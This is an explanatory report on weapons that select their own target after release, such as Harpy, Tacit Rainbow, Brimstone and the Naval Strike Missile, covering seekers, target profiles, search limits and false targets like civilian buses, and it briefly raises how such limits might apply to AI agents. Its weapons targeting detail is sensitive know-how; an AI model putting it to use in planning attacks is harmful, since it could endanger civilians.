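# Weapons that choose their target after release: accepted limits, and what they suggest for AI agents

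## What it means for a weapon to choose its target after release

A guided weapon can correct its course after release. Armed forces have used such weapons since the Second World War, and the great majority steer towards something a person picked out beforehand. A few use delegated target choice, in which operators send the weapon into an area with a stored description of a kind of target, such as a radar, tank or warship, and its sensor and processor determine which object it hits. People still set limits in advance, for instance on what may count as a target and where the weapon may search. "Choose" is a loose word here, because the processor compares sensor readings with a stored pattern and steers the weapon towards a match.

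The best-known example is Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radars and dives onto one when it transmits. The British missile Brimstone can search a stretch of ground for armoured vehicles. It is harder to establish how much the newest drones can do alone. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025 that can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does all of this alone, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later it says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These accounts conflict partly because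 facts are missing and partly because the word "autonomous" has no settled meaning. It helps to look at what happens in an attack and who decides what.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a scout reports a military convoy eight kilometres away, and a helicopter crew behind a ridge fires a missile at the convoy's lead truck. At release, the crew gives the missile the truck's position, speed and heading. The missile uses its motion sensors to navigate towards where the truck should be by then. Before it gets there, it switches on its seeker, the sensor and processor that detect a target and steer the missile towards it. The seeker may use heat, radar or sound. It detects objects that stand out from the background, then classifies each one by comparing its readings with those that mark a target. It then locks on to one object, which means it tracks that object and steers towards it until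 impact.

A person's choice of target can end at several points along this line. If the crew meant the lead truck and the missile hits it, the choice ended at release and the later steps carried it out. A data link can let a person keep choosing after release. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, point out that the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile can be given a new target in flight. Many loitering munitions, which are expendable armed aircraft that circle over an area, also have such a link. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, found that manufacturers advertise most existing models as needing an operator to authorise each strike, with the power to call it off. The name "loitering munition" is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a person or the weapon picks the target, although Scharre and Horowitz had reserved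 it for weapons that select targets by themselves.

A crew can also release a weapon without choosing a particular object. If the crew knew only that hostile trucks were somewhere in the valley, the seeker would determine which one to hit when it classified a truck and locked on to it. The hardware might be identical whether or not the crew had chosen a particular truck. A 2025 background paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, summarised in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, distinguishes identification before a weapon's activation from identification after it. Identification after activation ranges from recognising a target that somebody already intended to finding a new one, which is where the choice is delegated to the weapon.

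A person can choose a target without having a good view of it. Scharre and Horowitz explain that in air combat beyond visual range, the pilot has no picture of the other aircraft. A computer presents a contact, usually from radar, and the pilot weighs its altitude, its speed, its response to an electronic friend-or-foe signal and the general situation before deciding to fire. The pilot still chooses the target, but on thin evidence from a machine. Comparisons with delegated choice should start from this kind of decision rather than from a marksman looking through a sight.

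### Lock-on before launch and after it

With lock-on before launch, the seeker is already tracking the chosen target when the weapon is released. The crew may place a box or cross-hair over a vehicle on a video screen, and the seeker follows whatever they have marked. This ties the weapon to the object the person chose about as closely as possible. It also exposes the launcher, which is usually visible from any target the seeker can see. *Fire and forget* reports that a pilot firing the Maverick, an American air-to-ground missile, might first have to pop up and point the aircraft almost straight at the target, within reach of guns on the ground.

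With lock-on after launch, the seeker finds its target only in flight. The method is as old as homing weapons. Germany's wartime Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. St. John and Hester's *Missile Development Trade Studies to Accomplish Long Range Engagements*, written at the missile maker Lockheed Martin, gives three situations in which crews prefer lock-on after launch. The target may be too far away for the seeker to detect from the launcher. The crew may have to expose itself to get a line of sight to a nearer target. Or there may be many targets, under rules of engagement that do not require anyone to confirm one before launch. The first two are reasons to delay the search for a target already chosen, while the third comes much closer to a reason for not choosing a particular target.

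Finding the target after release is hard because errors grow during the flight. The reported position is slightly wrong, the missile drifts, and the target may turn or stop. In St. John and Hester's simulations, each extra kilometre of flight before the seeker picked up its target added about five seconds in which such errors could build. The convoy's lead truck, for example, might be driving across the missile's path at ten metres a second and brake to a halt just after release. A seeker that can detect trucks from three kilometres switches on after 25 seconds, when the truck is 250 metres from its predicted position, or a little under five degrees off the predicted bearing. A cheaper seeker with a range of one kilometre switches on after 35 seconds, when the truck is 350 metres from its predicted position and, because the missile is closer, about 19 degrees off the predicted bearing.

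St. John and Hester use the term "error basket" for the region where the target might be by then. The "acquisition basket" is the area or volume in which the seeker, once switched on, can detect and lock on to something. To find its truck, the missile needs an acquisition basket that covers the error basket, but a wider acquisition basket also takes in more of whatever else is on the road.

Crews who use lock-on after launch depend heavily on where and when they fire. Scharre and Horowitz note that a missile in this mode may carry no data on the particular aircraft the pilot wants to hit. It flies to a point, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters. The pilot therefore aims and times the shot so that only the intended aircraft should be in front of the seeker when it switches on.

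"Fire-and-forget" is a looser label than either kind of lock-on, and it causes a good deal of confusion. It means that the weapon needs no guidance from its operator after release. *Missile Guidance* explains that the phrase was applied to missiles with their own radar because the launching aircraft no longer had to keep a beam on the target, so it described the pilot's workload. St. John and Hester treat both kinds of lock-on as forms of fire-and-forget, and Scharre and Horowitz remark that projectiles have been fire-and-forget since the sling and stone. The label therefore covers a stone, a missile already tracking one chosen tank, and a Harpy launched without a specific radar as its target.

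A human choice of target also doesn't guarantee that anyone is supervising the weapon after release. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who fires a missile at a radar believed to be a legitimate target. The missile's seeker finds the radar, which turns out to be on the roof of a school. A person chose the radar, but the missile could not detect the school, and no one could intervene after launch.

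### Three degrees of delegation

The smallest degree is a **named object**. The crew picks the lead truck, and the weapon hits that truck or misses it.

The next case is a **particular group already located**. A commander chooses one formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft has found and sends weapons against it, and each weapon's seeker selects which tank to strike. The American sensor fuzed weapon works this way, releasing smaller munitions over the formation, each with its own seeker.

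The largest degree of choice is **any object of a given type inside an area**, such as any tank in this valley for the next half hour. The operator need not know at release whether the valley holds a tank. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) says of autonomous weapons generally that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. Only this degree fully delegates the choice of target. US policy draws a similar line, since the US Department of Defense (2023) does not accept a particular model of tank as a "specific target group".

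An attack on a located group can easily become a search for a type of target without anyone deciding that it should. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 36 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 12 kilometres in 20 minutes. If the drones now search the district for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, they are hunting for a type of target instead of attacking a known group, even though the software is the same and no one has given a new order.

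Whether a weapon chooses its own target depends on how it is used as much as on its design. The captain of a German submarine could have fired a Wren torpedo into empty sea and left it to find a ship. Scharre and Horowitz explain that captains did not do this because it would have wasted the torpedo. Captains instead found a ship first and fired at it, and the torpedo's microphones corrected their aim.

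Engineers' use of the word "autonomous" hides these differences. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, warn that missile makers use it to mean that a missile finds its pre-assigned target by itself. A brochure for an "autonomous" missile may therefore describe a weapon that does not choose what it attacks. St. John and Hester instead call an attack autonomous when the launching vehicle's own sensor located the target. The helicopter's shot at the convoy would not be autonomous by their definition, because a scout supplied the position, even though nobody controls the missile after release.

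### The convoy and the bus

When the seeker opens, four army trucks are standing on the road, and a bus has pulled up behind them. Whether the bus is in danger depends on whether it is inside the acquisition basket and whether it fits the target profile.

*'Target profiles' as a basis for rules* (Moyes, 2019) defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. In practice it is a set of sensor readings. Moyes worked on these papers at Article 36, a British campaign group, and stresses in its podcast *Target profiles and labels* that the profile is only a pattern of information and "isn't the real thing". A crude profile for the convoy might be a hot engine in a metal body between seven and thirteen metres long, on a road. Both the trucks and the bus fit it. The bus is then a false target, an object that is not a lawful or intended target but may match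 the profile, and the seeker may lock on to it even when the equipment is working properly.

Designers can tighten the profile, for example by requiring a radar return that a bus does not give. But a tighter profile also rejects some real targets, such as a truck under a tarpaulin or one whose engine has cooled. Crews can shrink the basket or fire when the road behind the convoy is empty, but a small basket can easily miss the convoy too, as the braking truck shows. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that automatic target recognition gets worse quickly in crowded surroundings and bad weather. If the crew had locked on to the lead truck before launch, the bus would matter far less, as long as the seeker kept its lock.

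According to an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, traditional homing munitions are automatic rather than autonomous, because they perform fixed functions against set categories of target and so behave predictably. The rule in the processor is predictable, but the outcome is less so, because an engineer who knows the rule still cannot tell whether a bus will be on the road when the seeker switches on. The further an operator moves from specifying a particular object towards specifying a type of target in an area, the more the outcome depends on facts that nobody knew at release.

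Armed forces nevertheless accepted delegation for some weapons and abandoned it for others. The first question is which limits on target, place and time, and which arrangements for stopping an attack, made delegation acceptable to them, and whether those limits held in use. The second question concerns AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions through tools, with little or no step-by-step approval. A company that tells an agent to delete every unused account on its servers has specified a type of account and an area, but has left the agent to decide which accounts to delete. Bondar and Mande connect the two subjects directly by proposing that military software that selects targets and directs drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon. For agents in general, the connection is less clear and depends on whether limits devised for a seeker,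 a patch of ground and a few minutes of flight can also work for software.

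## Loitering munitions that wait for a radar to transmit

An air-defence battery needs radar to find aircraft and guide its missiles towards them. The radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. Those pulses also reveal the radar's position, and an anti-radiation weapon homes in on them. The crew can easily defend against this by switching the radar off, so that the weapon loses the signal it was following.

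North Vietnamese crews beat American radar-seeking missiles by turning their radars off and on, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*. Air Power Australia, a defence website, describes how crews also kept their radars off while specialised aircraft called Wild Weasels cleared a corridor for the bombers, then turned them back on once the Wild Weasels had left. To keep the radars off, the Wild Weasels had to continue circling within reach of guns and short-range missiles. Faster missiles such as the American HARM did not solve this, because they fly only briefly and need the radar to transmit until impact to hit accurately.

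In June 1982, Israel flew drones as decoys towards Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrian crews switched on their radars to engage what looked like attacking aircraft, and Israeli forces struck the radars. This method works only if the defenders fall for the decoys and the attacker has a weapon ready to fire while the radars are on. Harpy needs no decoy, because it can wait in the air until a radar comes on. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) dates the start of Harpy's development to the 1980s and gives its purpose as countering the spread of sophisticated air defences.

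A pilot who fires at a transmitting radar aims at a particular signal, but someone who launches a weapon hours before any radar transmits can specify only a type of radar and an area, so the weapon picks the particular target. Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen identified only four operational loitering weapons that could find, track and attack a target with no human involvement after launch. All were Israeli, and three belonged to the Harpy family.

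### A Harpy mission

People make their decisions before launch, when planners choose a search area, a route to it and the radar signals that count as targets. A crew then launches the weapon from a canister on a truck or a ship. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* describes a battery of three launchers with 12 weapons each, so one battery can launch 36. Several weapons can cover the same target area without overlapping, according to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*.

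Harpy flies by satellite positioning or along a pre-programmed route to the area where, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it has permission to attack. Its seeker switches on only when it gets there, so it should not attack radars it passes on the way.

Inside the area, the seeker picks up transmissions and the processor compares them with stored ones. Radar types differ in frequency, in the length and spacing of their pulses, and in how quickly the beam sweeps, so a processor that measures all of these can often tell a missile battery's radar from an airport's. Watts and Bode mention only a match with pre-specified frequencies. Frequency alone would be a much cruder test because different kinds of radar share the same bands.

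If more than one radar matches, stored rules can determine which one the weapon attacks first. Suppose the planners rank the radar that guides a battery's missiles above the one that searches for aircraft. If only the search radar is transmitting when Harpy arrives, the weapon could attack it immediately or wait for the guidance radar to transmit. Harpy can't consult an operator, so its program must contain a rule for how long to wait. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that a weapon that cannot find its priority target is supposed to move on to secondary ones.

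Harpy then dives at the radar and explodes. If the crew switches the radar off during the dive, Harpy breaks off, returns to its circling pattern and resumes searching. This defeats the North Vietnamese trick. Watts and Bode quote IAI calling this an "abort", but it involves no human judgement about the target. It prevents the weapon from being wasted on a radar it can no longer detect. If the radar keeps transmitting, Harpy continues its dive regardless of what is next to the radar.

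IAI unveiled a new version, Harpy NG, in 2016. IAI said it had extended the seeker's coverage to much lower frequencies, to deal with all types of air-defence radar, and had put the seeker into the airframe of Harop, a related weapon that an operator guides by camera. Ynetnews reports that the new model can fly for about nine hours, 40 percent longer than its predecessor, which implies roughly six and a half hours for the older one. Operators can also load several attack scenarios, so that if the primary target is absent, Harpy NG can strike a secondary target or crash in a predetermined area. Crashing in an empty area is much less risky than striking a lower-priority target, because it ends the mission without an attack.

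The extra endurance means that the planners' information is older by the time of the attack. Harpy NG's average speed is 120 kilometres an hour, according to Ynetnews, so it needs an hour and 40 minutes to reach an area 200 kilometres away and can then wait there for more than seven hours. In that time, a mobile radar could move into a town without leaving the permitted area. The wider frequency coverage lets the seeker receive more kinds of enemy radar, but also more transmissions from everyone else.

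### Tacit Rainbow

The United States spent a decade on a similar weapon, called Tacit Rainbow, and then cancelled it. Northrop began full-scale development in 1981, under such secrecy that officials could not acknowledge the programme existed. The missile was a little over eight feet long, with a small jet engine and a 40-pound warhead. Bombers or fighters were to release it in swarms ahead of the main attack. Each missile would fly to a set position, circle, search for the radars it was programmed to find, and attack one. The National Interest's *Tacit Rainbow* gives its claimed endurance as 80 minutes.

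The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991) found that the Air Force had gone straight to full-scale development without clearly defining what it needed the missile to do. The services did not agree on a requirement until 1985. The original contract had a target cost of $110.9 million and a completion date of July 1983, and a design review that year showed that the missile did not meet its specification. In 1986 the Air Force added $160.6 million and capped its total liability at $372.2 million. Northrop's costs passed the cap early in 1989, and the company had to absorb the excess, which it expected to reach $100 million.

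In 1985, Navy scientists at the China Lake weapons laboratory recommended ending Northrop's contract and inviting new bids. The Los Angeles Times' *Paisley Halted Experts' Attempt to Kill Missile* reported that Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the Navy, overruled them. Northrop had adapted a general-purpose drone, which had trouble turning, and the seeker also had faults. Navy sources told the newspaper that the price per missile had risen from $30,000 to $300,000.

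Testing did little to help the programme. In March 1988 the Air Force blamed a nine-month delay on poor workmanship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Northrop Missile Delayed 9 Months*. *Defense Acquisition Programs* (1989), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes numerous problems in the contractor's tests and one completely successful flight, from which the Air Force concluded that the basic design was feasible. The seeker also did well when a crewed aircraft carried it. The Federation of American Scientists' page *AGM-136 Tacit Rainbow* reports more than 30 test launches over the programme's life. In *Electronic Warfare* (1991), GAO still judged the missile unreliable in testing and noted that the Air Force had never flown the production version.

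According to the Inspector General's audit, the seeker's software had passed its qualification and reliability tests. The mission planning system, which B-52 crews would use to program the missile and set its limits before launch, had technical problems and was a year late and $1 million over budget. This matters for delegated choice because the system for setting the missile's limits lagged behind the software for detecting its target.

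The Air Force withdrew from the ground-launched version of Tacit Rainbow in December 1988 and the Navy from the air-launched version in April 1989, both for budget reasons. The Navy's withdrawal cut the estimated cost of the air-launched programme from about $4.4 billion to $3.3 billion. In October 1989 Congress deferred production money until operational tests succeeded. The Secretary of Defense cancelled Tacit Rainbow in December 1990, and the programme ended in 1991. The museum and FAS both attribute the cancellation to the budget. Poor test results made the missile harder to justify, but neither the results nor the budget problems were related to the missile choosing its own target.

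Neither the 1989 review nor the Inspector General's audit contains an objection to autonomy, but this is weak evidence because the auditors were examining costs, contracts and tests. The treatment of the missile's rivals is stronger evidence. Congress had revived Seek Spinner, a ground-launched weapon for the same job, and in 1988 the Secretary of Defense ordered an evaluation of Harpy. GAO reports that Air Force and Army officials thought neither was suitable because aircraft could not launch them and they did not fit the Army's launcher. If these officials had objected to a weapon choosing its own target, the objection would have applied equally to the missile they preferred. A contemporary press report, quoted in the forum thread *McDonnell Douglas Ground Launched Tacit Rainbow mugs*, describes a joint requirements study as strongly supportive, although doubts about affordability remained.

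The Soviet Union tried to bring Tacit Rainbow under the START nuclear arms treaty, but FAS says the dispute was about the missile's range and whether it might carry a nuclear warhead. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the end of several other loitering programmes partly to controversy over autonomous targeting. They do not include Tacit Rainbow among their examples, and the evidence here suggests that money and poor performance ended it.

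### The military case for waiting

Protecting aircrews was a serious reason to want these weapons. Wild Weasel crews had to circle within reach of the guns, and an uncrewed weapon could do that instead. But GAO describes Tacit Rainbow as a supplement to crewed aircraft that would not replace any existing missile, so crews would still have flown into defended airspace, though presumably with better odds.

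The danger to crews is also a better argument for removing the pilot than for delegating the choice of target. Where a data link works, an operator at a safe distance can approve each attack. IAI offers this option on the Mini Harpy, a smaller weapon it unveiled in 2019. Watts and Bode explain that when the weapon's radio seeker detects a radar, a camera can turn towards the source so that an operator can see it before approving the strike. IAI also sells the Mini Harpy with a fully autonomous option.

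Delegation is easier to defend when the enemy is jamming the link or when a radar transmits too briefly for anyone to respond. Boaz Levy, an IAI executive, told Janes that the Mini Harpy was for fast-moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. Even then, a camera can remove some of the urgency, because an operator may still find a silent radar if it transmitted long enough to reveal its position and its crew hasn't driven it away. The early Harpy had no camera, so it could pursue a radar only while the radar was transmitting.

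These weapons can also be useful without hitting anything. According to the National Museum of the USAF, if the enemy kept its radars off for fear of Tacit Rainbow, the main attack could still get through. Such a mission harms nobody on the ground. But the effect lasts only while a weapon is overhead, or while the defenders believe one is. Keeping an area under threat for eight hours with missiles that last 80 minutes takes six in succession, even if none of that time is spent flying there. Six would cost $180,000 at $30,000 each, or $1.8 million at $300,000 each. The rise in price therefore weakened the military case for Tacit Rainbow as well as straining its budget. One Harpy NG could cover much of the same period.

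Suppression also raises the risk that the weapon will attack the wrong radar. Military crews who know a weapon is overhead have a strong reason to turn their radars off, but air traffic controllers, merchant ships and a neighbouring country's air force may know nothing about it and keep transmitting. The more effectively the weapon suppresses its intended targets, the larger the share of the remaining signals that comes from these other radars. By then, only the comparison with stored signals and the boundary of the search area protect them.

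The last argument for delegation is that **a radar can be identified by its own signal**, which the weapon compares with stored signals. A hot engine in a metal body could belong to an army truck or a bus, but a missile-guidance radar has a much more distinctive signal and an obvious military purpose. The battery must also transmit that signal to use the radar. An anti-radiation seeker can therefore start with better evidence than one that relies on heat or shape.

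The argument works best for a type of missile-guidance radar that only the enemy operates. Even a perfect match identifies the radar's type but not its owner, and countries on opposite sides of a dispute can buy the same equipment. India used its Russian-made S-400 air-defence system in 2025, and Watts and Bode cite commentators who expect a Taiwanese weapon modelled on Harpy to hunt Chinese S-400s in a war. The signal type would not show whether a battery was Indian or Chinese. Limiting the search area can exclude most friendly and neutral radars on land, but it helps less with ships and aircraft, which can carry their radars into the area.

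Search radars are even harder to identify as military targets, because airports, ships and weather services also use radar, and some civil and military radars share frequency bands. A civil air traffic radar may also send its data to the armed forces. Whether it is then a lawful target depends on how they use the data and what harm an attack would do, and the seeker can't measure either. An enemy can also set up a cheap transmitter that imitates a missile battery, and place it where a strike would do the most political damage to the side that launched the munition.

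Even the right radar may stand among civilians, like the one on the school roof, and its signal carries no information about them. Harpy NG's 15-kilogram warhead is small compared with air-dropped bombs, which limits the damage but does not protect someone beside the antenna. Only the planners can judge the surroundings, and they must do so before launch.

It is much less clear how often these problems arise in practice. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but names no conflict and gives no count of mistaken attacks. The case for self-identification rests largely on how radars work, and there is little public evidence about how well Harpy's seeker tells one radar from another.

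### Exports and combat use

Watts and Bode list five users of Harpy: Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. The Chinese purchase caused a long dispute between Israel and the United States. According to DIMSE's *The Harpy*, an entry in a database on Israeli arms exports, Israel sold the weapons to China in 1995, and observers spotted them in a Chinese exercise in 2002. When they were due for an upgrade in Israel in 2004, the United States demanded that Israel seize them. Israel argued that they contained no American components and eventually sent them back without the upgrade. The entry describes a dispute over who should have the weapon and whether the United States had any claim over it, and mentions no objection to how Harpy selected its targets.

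Taiwan has since developed the Chien Hsiang, the weapon modelled on Harpy. Watts and Bode cite a description of it as a near-copy, although officials at the institute that makes it call the resemblance coincidental. The institute planned to deliver 104 by 2025. Like Harpy, it can reportedly break off an attack and go back to circling if the radar switches off.

The United States evaluated Harpy in the late 1980s and may now buy it after all. In *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems*, Singsit (2026) reported in June that Palladyne AI, an American company, would manufacture IAI's loitering munitions and market them to the US military. The agreement does not mean that the military has ordered any.

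Some press reports say India used Harpy in its fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, but others name Harop. On 8 May India's defence ministry said that its forces had attacked air-defence radars at several places in Pakistan and that it had learnt that a system at Lahore had been "neutralised", but it did not name the weapon. *India's Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan* (Nautiyal, 2025), a report from the news agency ANI, attributed the attacks to Harpy. Pakistan said it had shot down 25 Harops. In newspaper reports collected by India's defence research organisation, DRDO (2025), Indian official sources also said Harop was used in the strikes on Karachi and Lahore. SSPC (2025), an Indian research group, noted that official sources had not confirmed which systems India used.

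Identifying the model would not show how India used it. The War Zone's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* (2025) explains that Harop can attack while an operator watches through its camera, or find a radar by itself with a radiation seeker. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that both Harop and Harpy NG have a human-controlled mode and an autonomous one apparently reserved for attacks on air defences. India's reported targets were air defences, so autonomous use is plausible, but none of these accounts establishes it.

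It is uncertain more generally whether Harpy has attacked autonomously. IAI calls it fully autonomous and says it has succeeded in combat. If it has, some of those attacks were probably autonomous. But Watts and Bode caution that they cannot know whether armed forces have fielded the autonomous features of the weapons in their catalogue, because the rules crews follow are uncertain. Debris may show which model hit a radar, but establishing whether a person approved the dive would probably require the operator's records.

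## Missiles that search for a type of vehicle or ship

A missile battery's radar transmits a signal that helps a weapon identify it, but a tank or a frigate may transmit nothing. A missile searching for one has to recognise it from radar echoes or heat, which buses and ferries also produce. Few missiles are designed to do this. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen gave three examples: Britain's Brimstone, the Norwegian Naval Strike Missile (NSM) with its air-launched relative, the Joint Strike Missile (JSM), and the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM).

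### How Brimstone recognises a tank

The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted Brimstone for a war with the Soviet Union, in which a few jets would have faced long columns of armour. With an ordinary laser-guided missile, someone has to keep a laser on each tank until impact, which limits how many tanks a crew can attack before it has to leave. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron leader, lists little work for the crew and several kills on each pass among the requirements. A Tornado jet could carry 12 Brimstones.

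The seeker is a 94-gigahertz radar, whose wavelength of about three millimetres lets a small antenna form a narrow beam. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, a trade-press article, gives the beam's width as one degree and says that rain, fog, smoke and dust hardly affect it. A kilometre ahead of the missile, the beam is about 17 metres across, wider than a tank is long, so its direction alone cannot reveal a tank's shape. The radar gets finer detail by measuring distance. It changes its frequency continuously, so the frequency of each echo shows when the radar sent it and therefore how far away the reflecting surface is. A tank's turret, gun and sloping hull return echoes from slightly different distances, in a pattern unlike that from the sides and windows of a bus.

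CSIS says that recognition algorithms evaluate the resulting high-resolution images. Mulholland lists the intended targets as tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence vehicles. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the missile can reportedly recognise buses, cars and buildings and reject them as targets.

Before launch, the crew enters the target's expected position and the points at which the missile should start searching, stop searching and destroy itself. The crew also has to judge whether civilians or friendly troops are inside the search area, because the seeker cannot.

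When a crew fires several missiles together, they need some way of dividing up the targets, or they might all hit the tank with the strongest echo. Mulholland describes three arrangements:

- In a point attack, every missile searches the same patch of ground.
- In a column attack, the missiles take different vehicles in a line, each counting along to the one its place in the release order gives it.
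- In an area attack, each missile works out its own search area from the target position and the release order.

Boulanin and Verbruggen describe missiles in a salvo as coordinating with each other, but in 2006 Mulholland still listed a data link as a future improvement, so the missiles apparently followed a shared plan without exchanging information in flight. Such a plan can fail if two seekers count the vehicles differently. Suppose one missile should hit the second tank in a column and another the third. If the first missile's seeker fails to detect the leading tank, it counts the third tank as the second, and both missiles hit the same tank. Army Technology, a trade reference site, claims only that the missiles' algorithms make double hits less likely.

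In the RAF's 2005 trials of Brimstone, 21 of 22 missiles hit. The trials covered every attack mode and both stationary and moving targets, but Mulholland does not mention any civilian vehicles on the range. The result is good evidence that Brimstone hits armour, but little evidence of what else it might hit.

### Why the RAF added a laser

Brimstone entered service in 2005, when British crews were fighting insurgents in Iraq rather than Soviet tank divisions. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the missile's radar seeker and fire-and-forget mode had caused difficulties for planners ever since. The RAF obtained urgent funding to add a seeker that follows a laser spot, so that a person could direct the missile onto a particular object and reduce the risk of hitting the wrong one.

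Defense Media Network attributes the change to new rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and how they may attack. These rules required a person to watch the target until impact, so forces could not use the radar-only missile. The article adds that a school bus full of children has much the same radar signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents.

That and the claim that Brimstone rejects buses can both be true, though they appear to conflict. A profile for armoured vehicles can exclude both buses and pickups. But once the enemy drives pickups, crews need a profile that accepts them, and one that loose may also accept buses. Even a radar that could distinguish the two would not show whether a pickup was carrying insurgents or a farmer's family. The radar-only mode had depended on the enemy using vehicles that civilians do not drive.

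It is unclear whether the rules banned the radar-only mode outright, because Defense Media Network does not quote them and the Ministry of Defence gave FlightGlobal few details of the upgrade. However, both accounts describe the same problem.

Brimstone kept its radar when the laser was added, and the best-documented combat use of the radar-only mode came three years later. *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011), a British government news story, describes a dawn mission to Sebha, in southern Libya, on 15 September. NATO had located a large concentration of the former regime's armoured vehicles. Tornado crews fired about two dozen Brimstones at it, using radar to guide each missile to a separate target. Nobody had used the salvo technique in combat before. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the government thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged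 others.

This delegated less than sending missiles to look for any tank in the desert, because NATO had already found the group and the seekers only divided its vehicles among the missiles. The evidence of success is incomplete. Seven or eight burning vehicles account for about a third of the missiles, and the government had not finished its damage assessment. Defense Media Network reports a 98 percent success rate for more than 120 Brimstones fired in Libya, which allows only two or three failures in 120 shots. If that figure includes the Sebha salvo, almost all the remaining missiles must have succeeded too, and neither account shows this. The 98 percent figure may mostly reflect laser-guided shots.

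MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023), which the manufacturer was still distributing in 2025, lists three modes: laser guidance alone for stationary targets that reflect little radar, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and a fire-and-forget attack on several targets at once. Janes reports that the newer Brimstone 3A keeps both the laser and radar seekers. Customers can therefore still buy a missile that chooses its own targets, and crews can also use it without delegating that choice.

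### Matching a ship to its class

Warships are easier to tell apart than trucks because navies build them in small classes with distinctive outlines. The NSM and JSM, both made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg, use these outlines to identify ships. The NSM flies from ships and coastal launchers and the JSM from F-35 fighters, but they share a seeker and mission-planning system, according to a company briefing (Kongsberg, 2014). The seeker takes infrared images in two wavelength bands. It emits nothing, so a ship cannot detect the missile by picking up its radar.

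Before a mission, operators prepare a target profile from a photograph, drawing, silhouette or infrared image of the ship, which may come from a published reference book. Software helps them mark the outline and waterline, and they specify where the missile should strike and how its fuze should work. They store the profile in a target library. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the library also holds three-dimensional infrared models, which matter because the same frigate looks long from the side and narrow from ahead. In flight, the missile compares features in its infrared image of the ship with these models to determine the ship's class. People prepare each template individually, whereas learned image recognition derives its own criteria from many pictures.

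Kongsberg's briefing and Boulanin and Verbruggen's account of 2017 together give these settings before launch:

- the type of target, down to a class of ship
- zones where the missile may attack, must not attack or must not fly
- altitude restrictions
- the heading from which it approaches the target
- criteria for flight time, search area and the risk of detection by the target

The last group may not contain limits at all. Kongsberg lists "minimum time of flight", "minimum detection by target" and "maximum search area" among its criteria for generating a route. These could equally be goals, meaning the fastest flight, the least exposure and the widest search. "Maximum search area" would then mean searching as much sea as possible, rather than a limit on the search. Boulanin and Verbruggen list "minimum time of flight" as a parameter the operator sets, which suggests a period during which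 the missile must not attack.

The briefing also describes an emergency launch in which the missile flies straight along a given bearing without target data. It does not explain what the seeker would accept as a target in that case.

Kongsberg's later descriptions are similar. Its data sheet for an air-launched version of the NSM says the seeker will "autonomously locate, recognize, classify and home on target" (Kongsberg, 2023), and its *2025 KDA missile Brochure* (2025) advertises a precise point of impact for each ship class. Military & Aerospace Electronics, a trade magazine, reported a US Navy order for the NSM worth $960.8 million in November 2024.

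Gary Holst, a Kongsberg director, told the defence news site Warrior Maven that the NSM picks out its designated ship from a group by class and attacks only that ship. This works if the group contains only one ship of that class. If three sister ships are sailing together, the missile would need the designated ship's position or some other distinguishing feature to avoid choosing among them.

Much less information is public about how LRASM selects a target, and in 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found too little to describe it. gCaptain, a maritime news site, described the missile as designed to find specific targets within groups of ships. If the crew has already chosen those targets, US policy would count that use as semi-autonomous.

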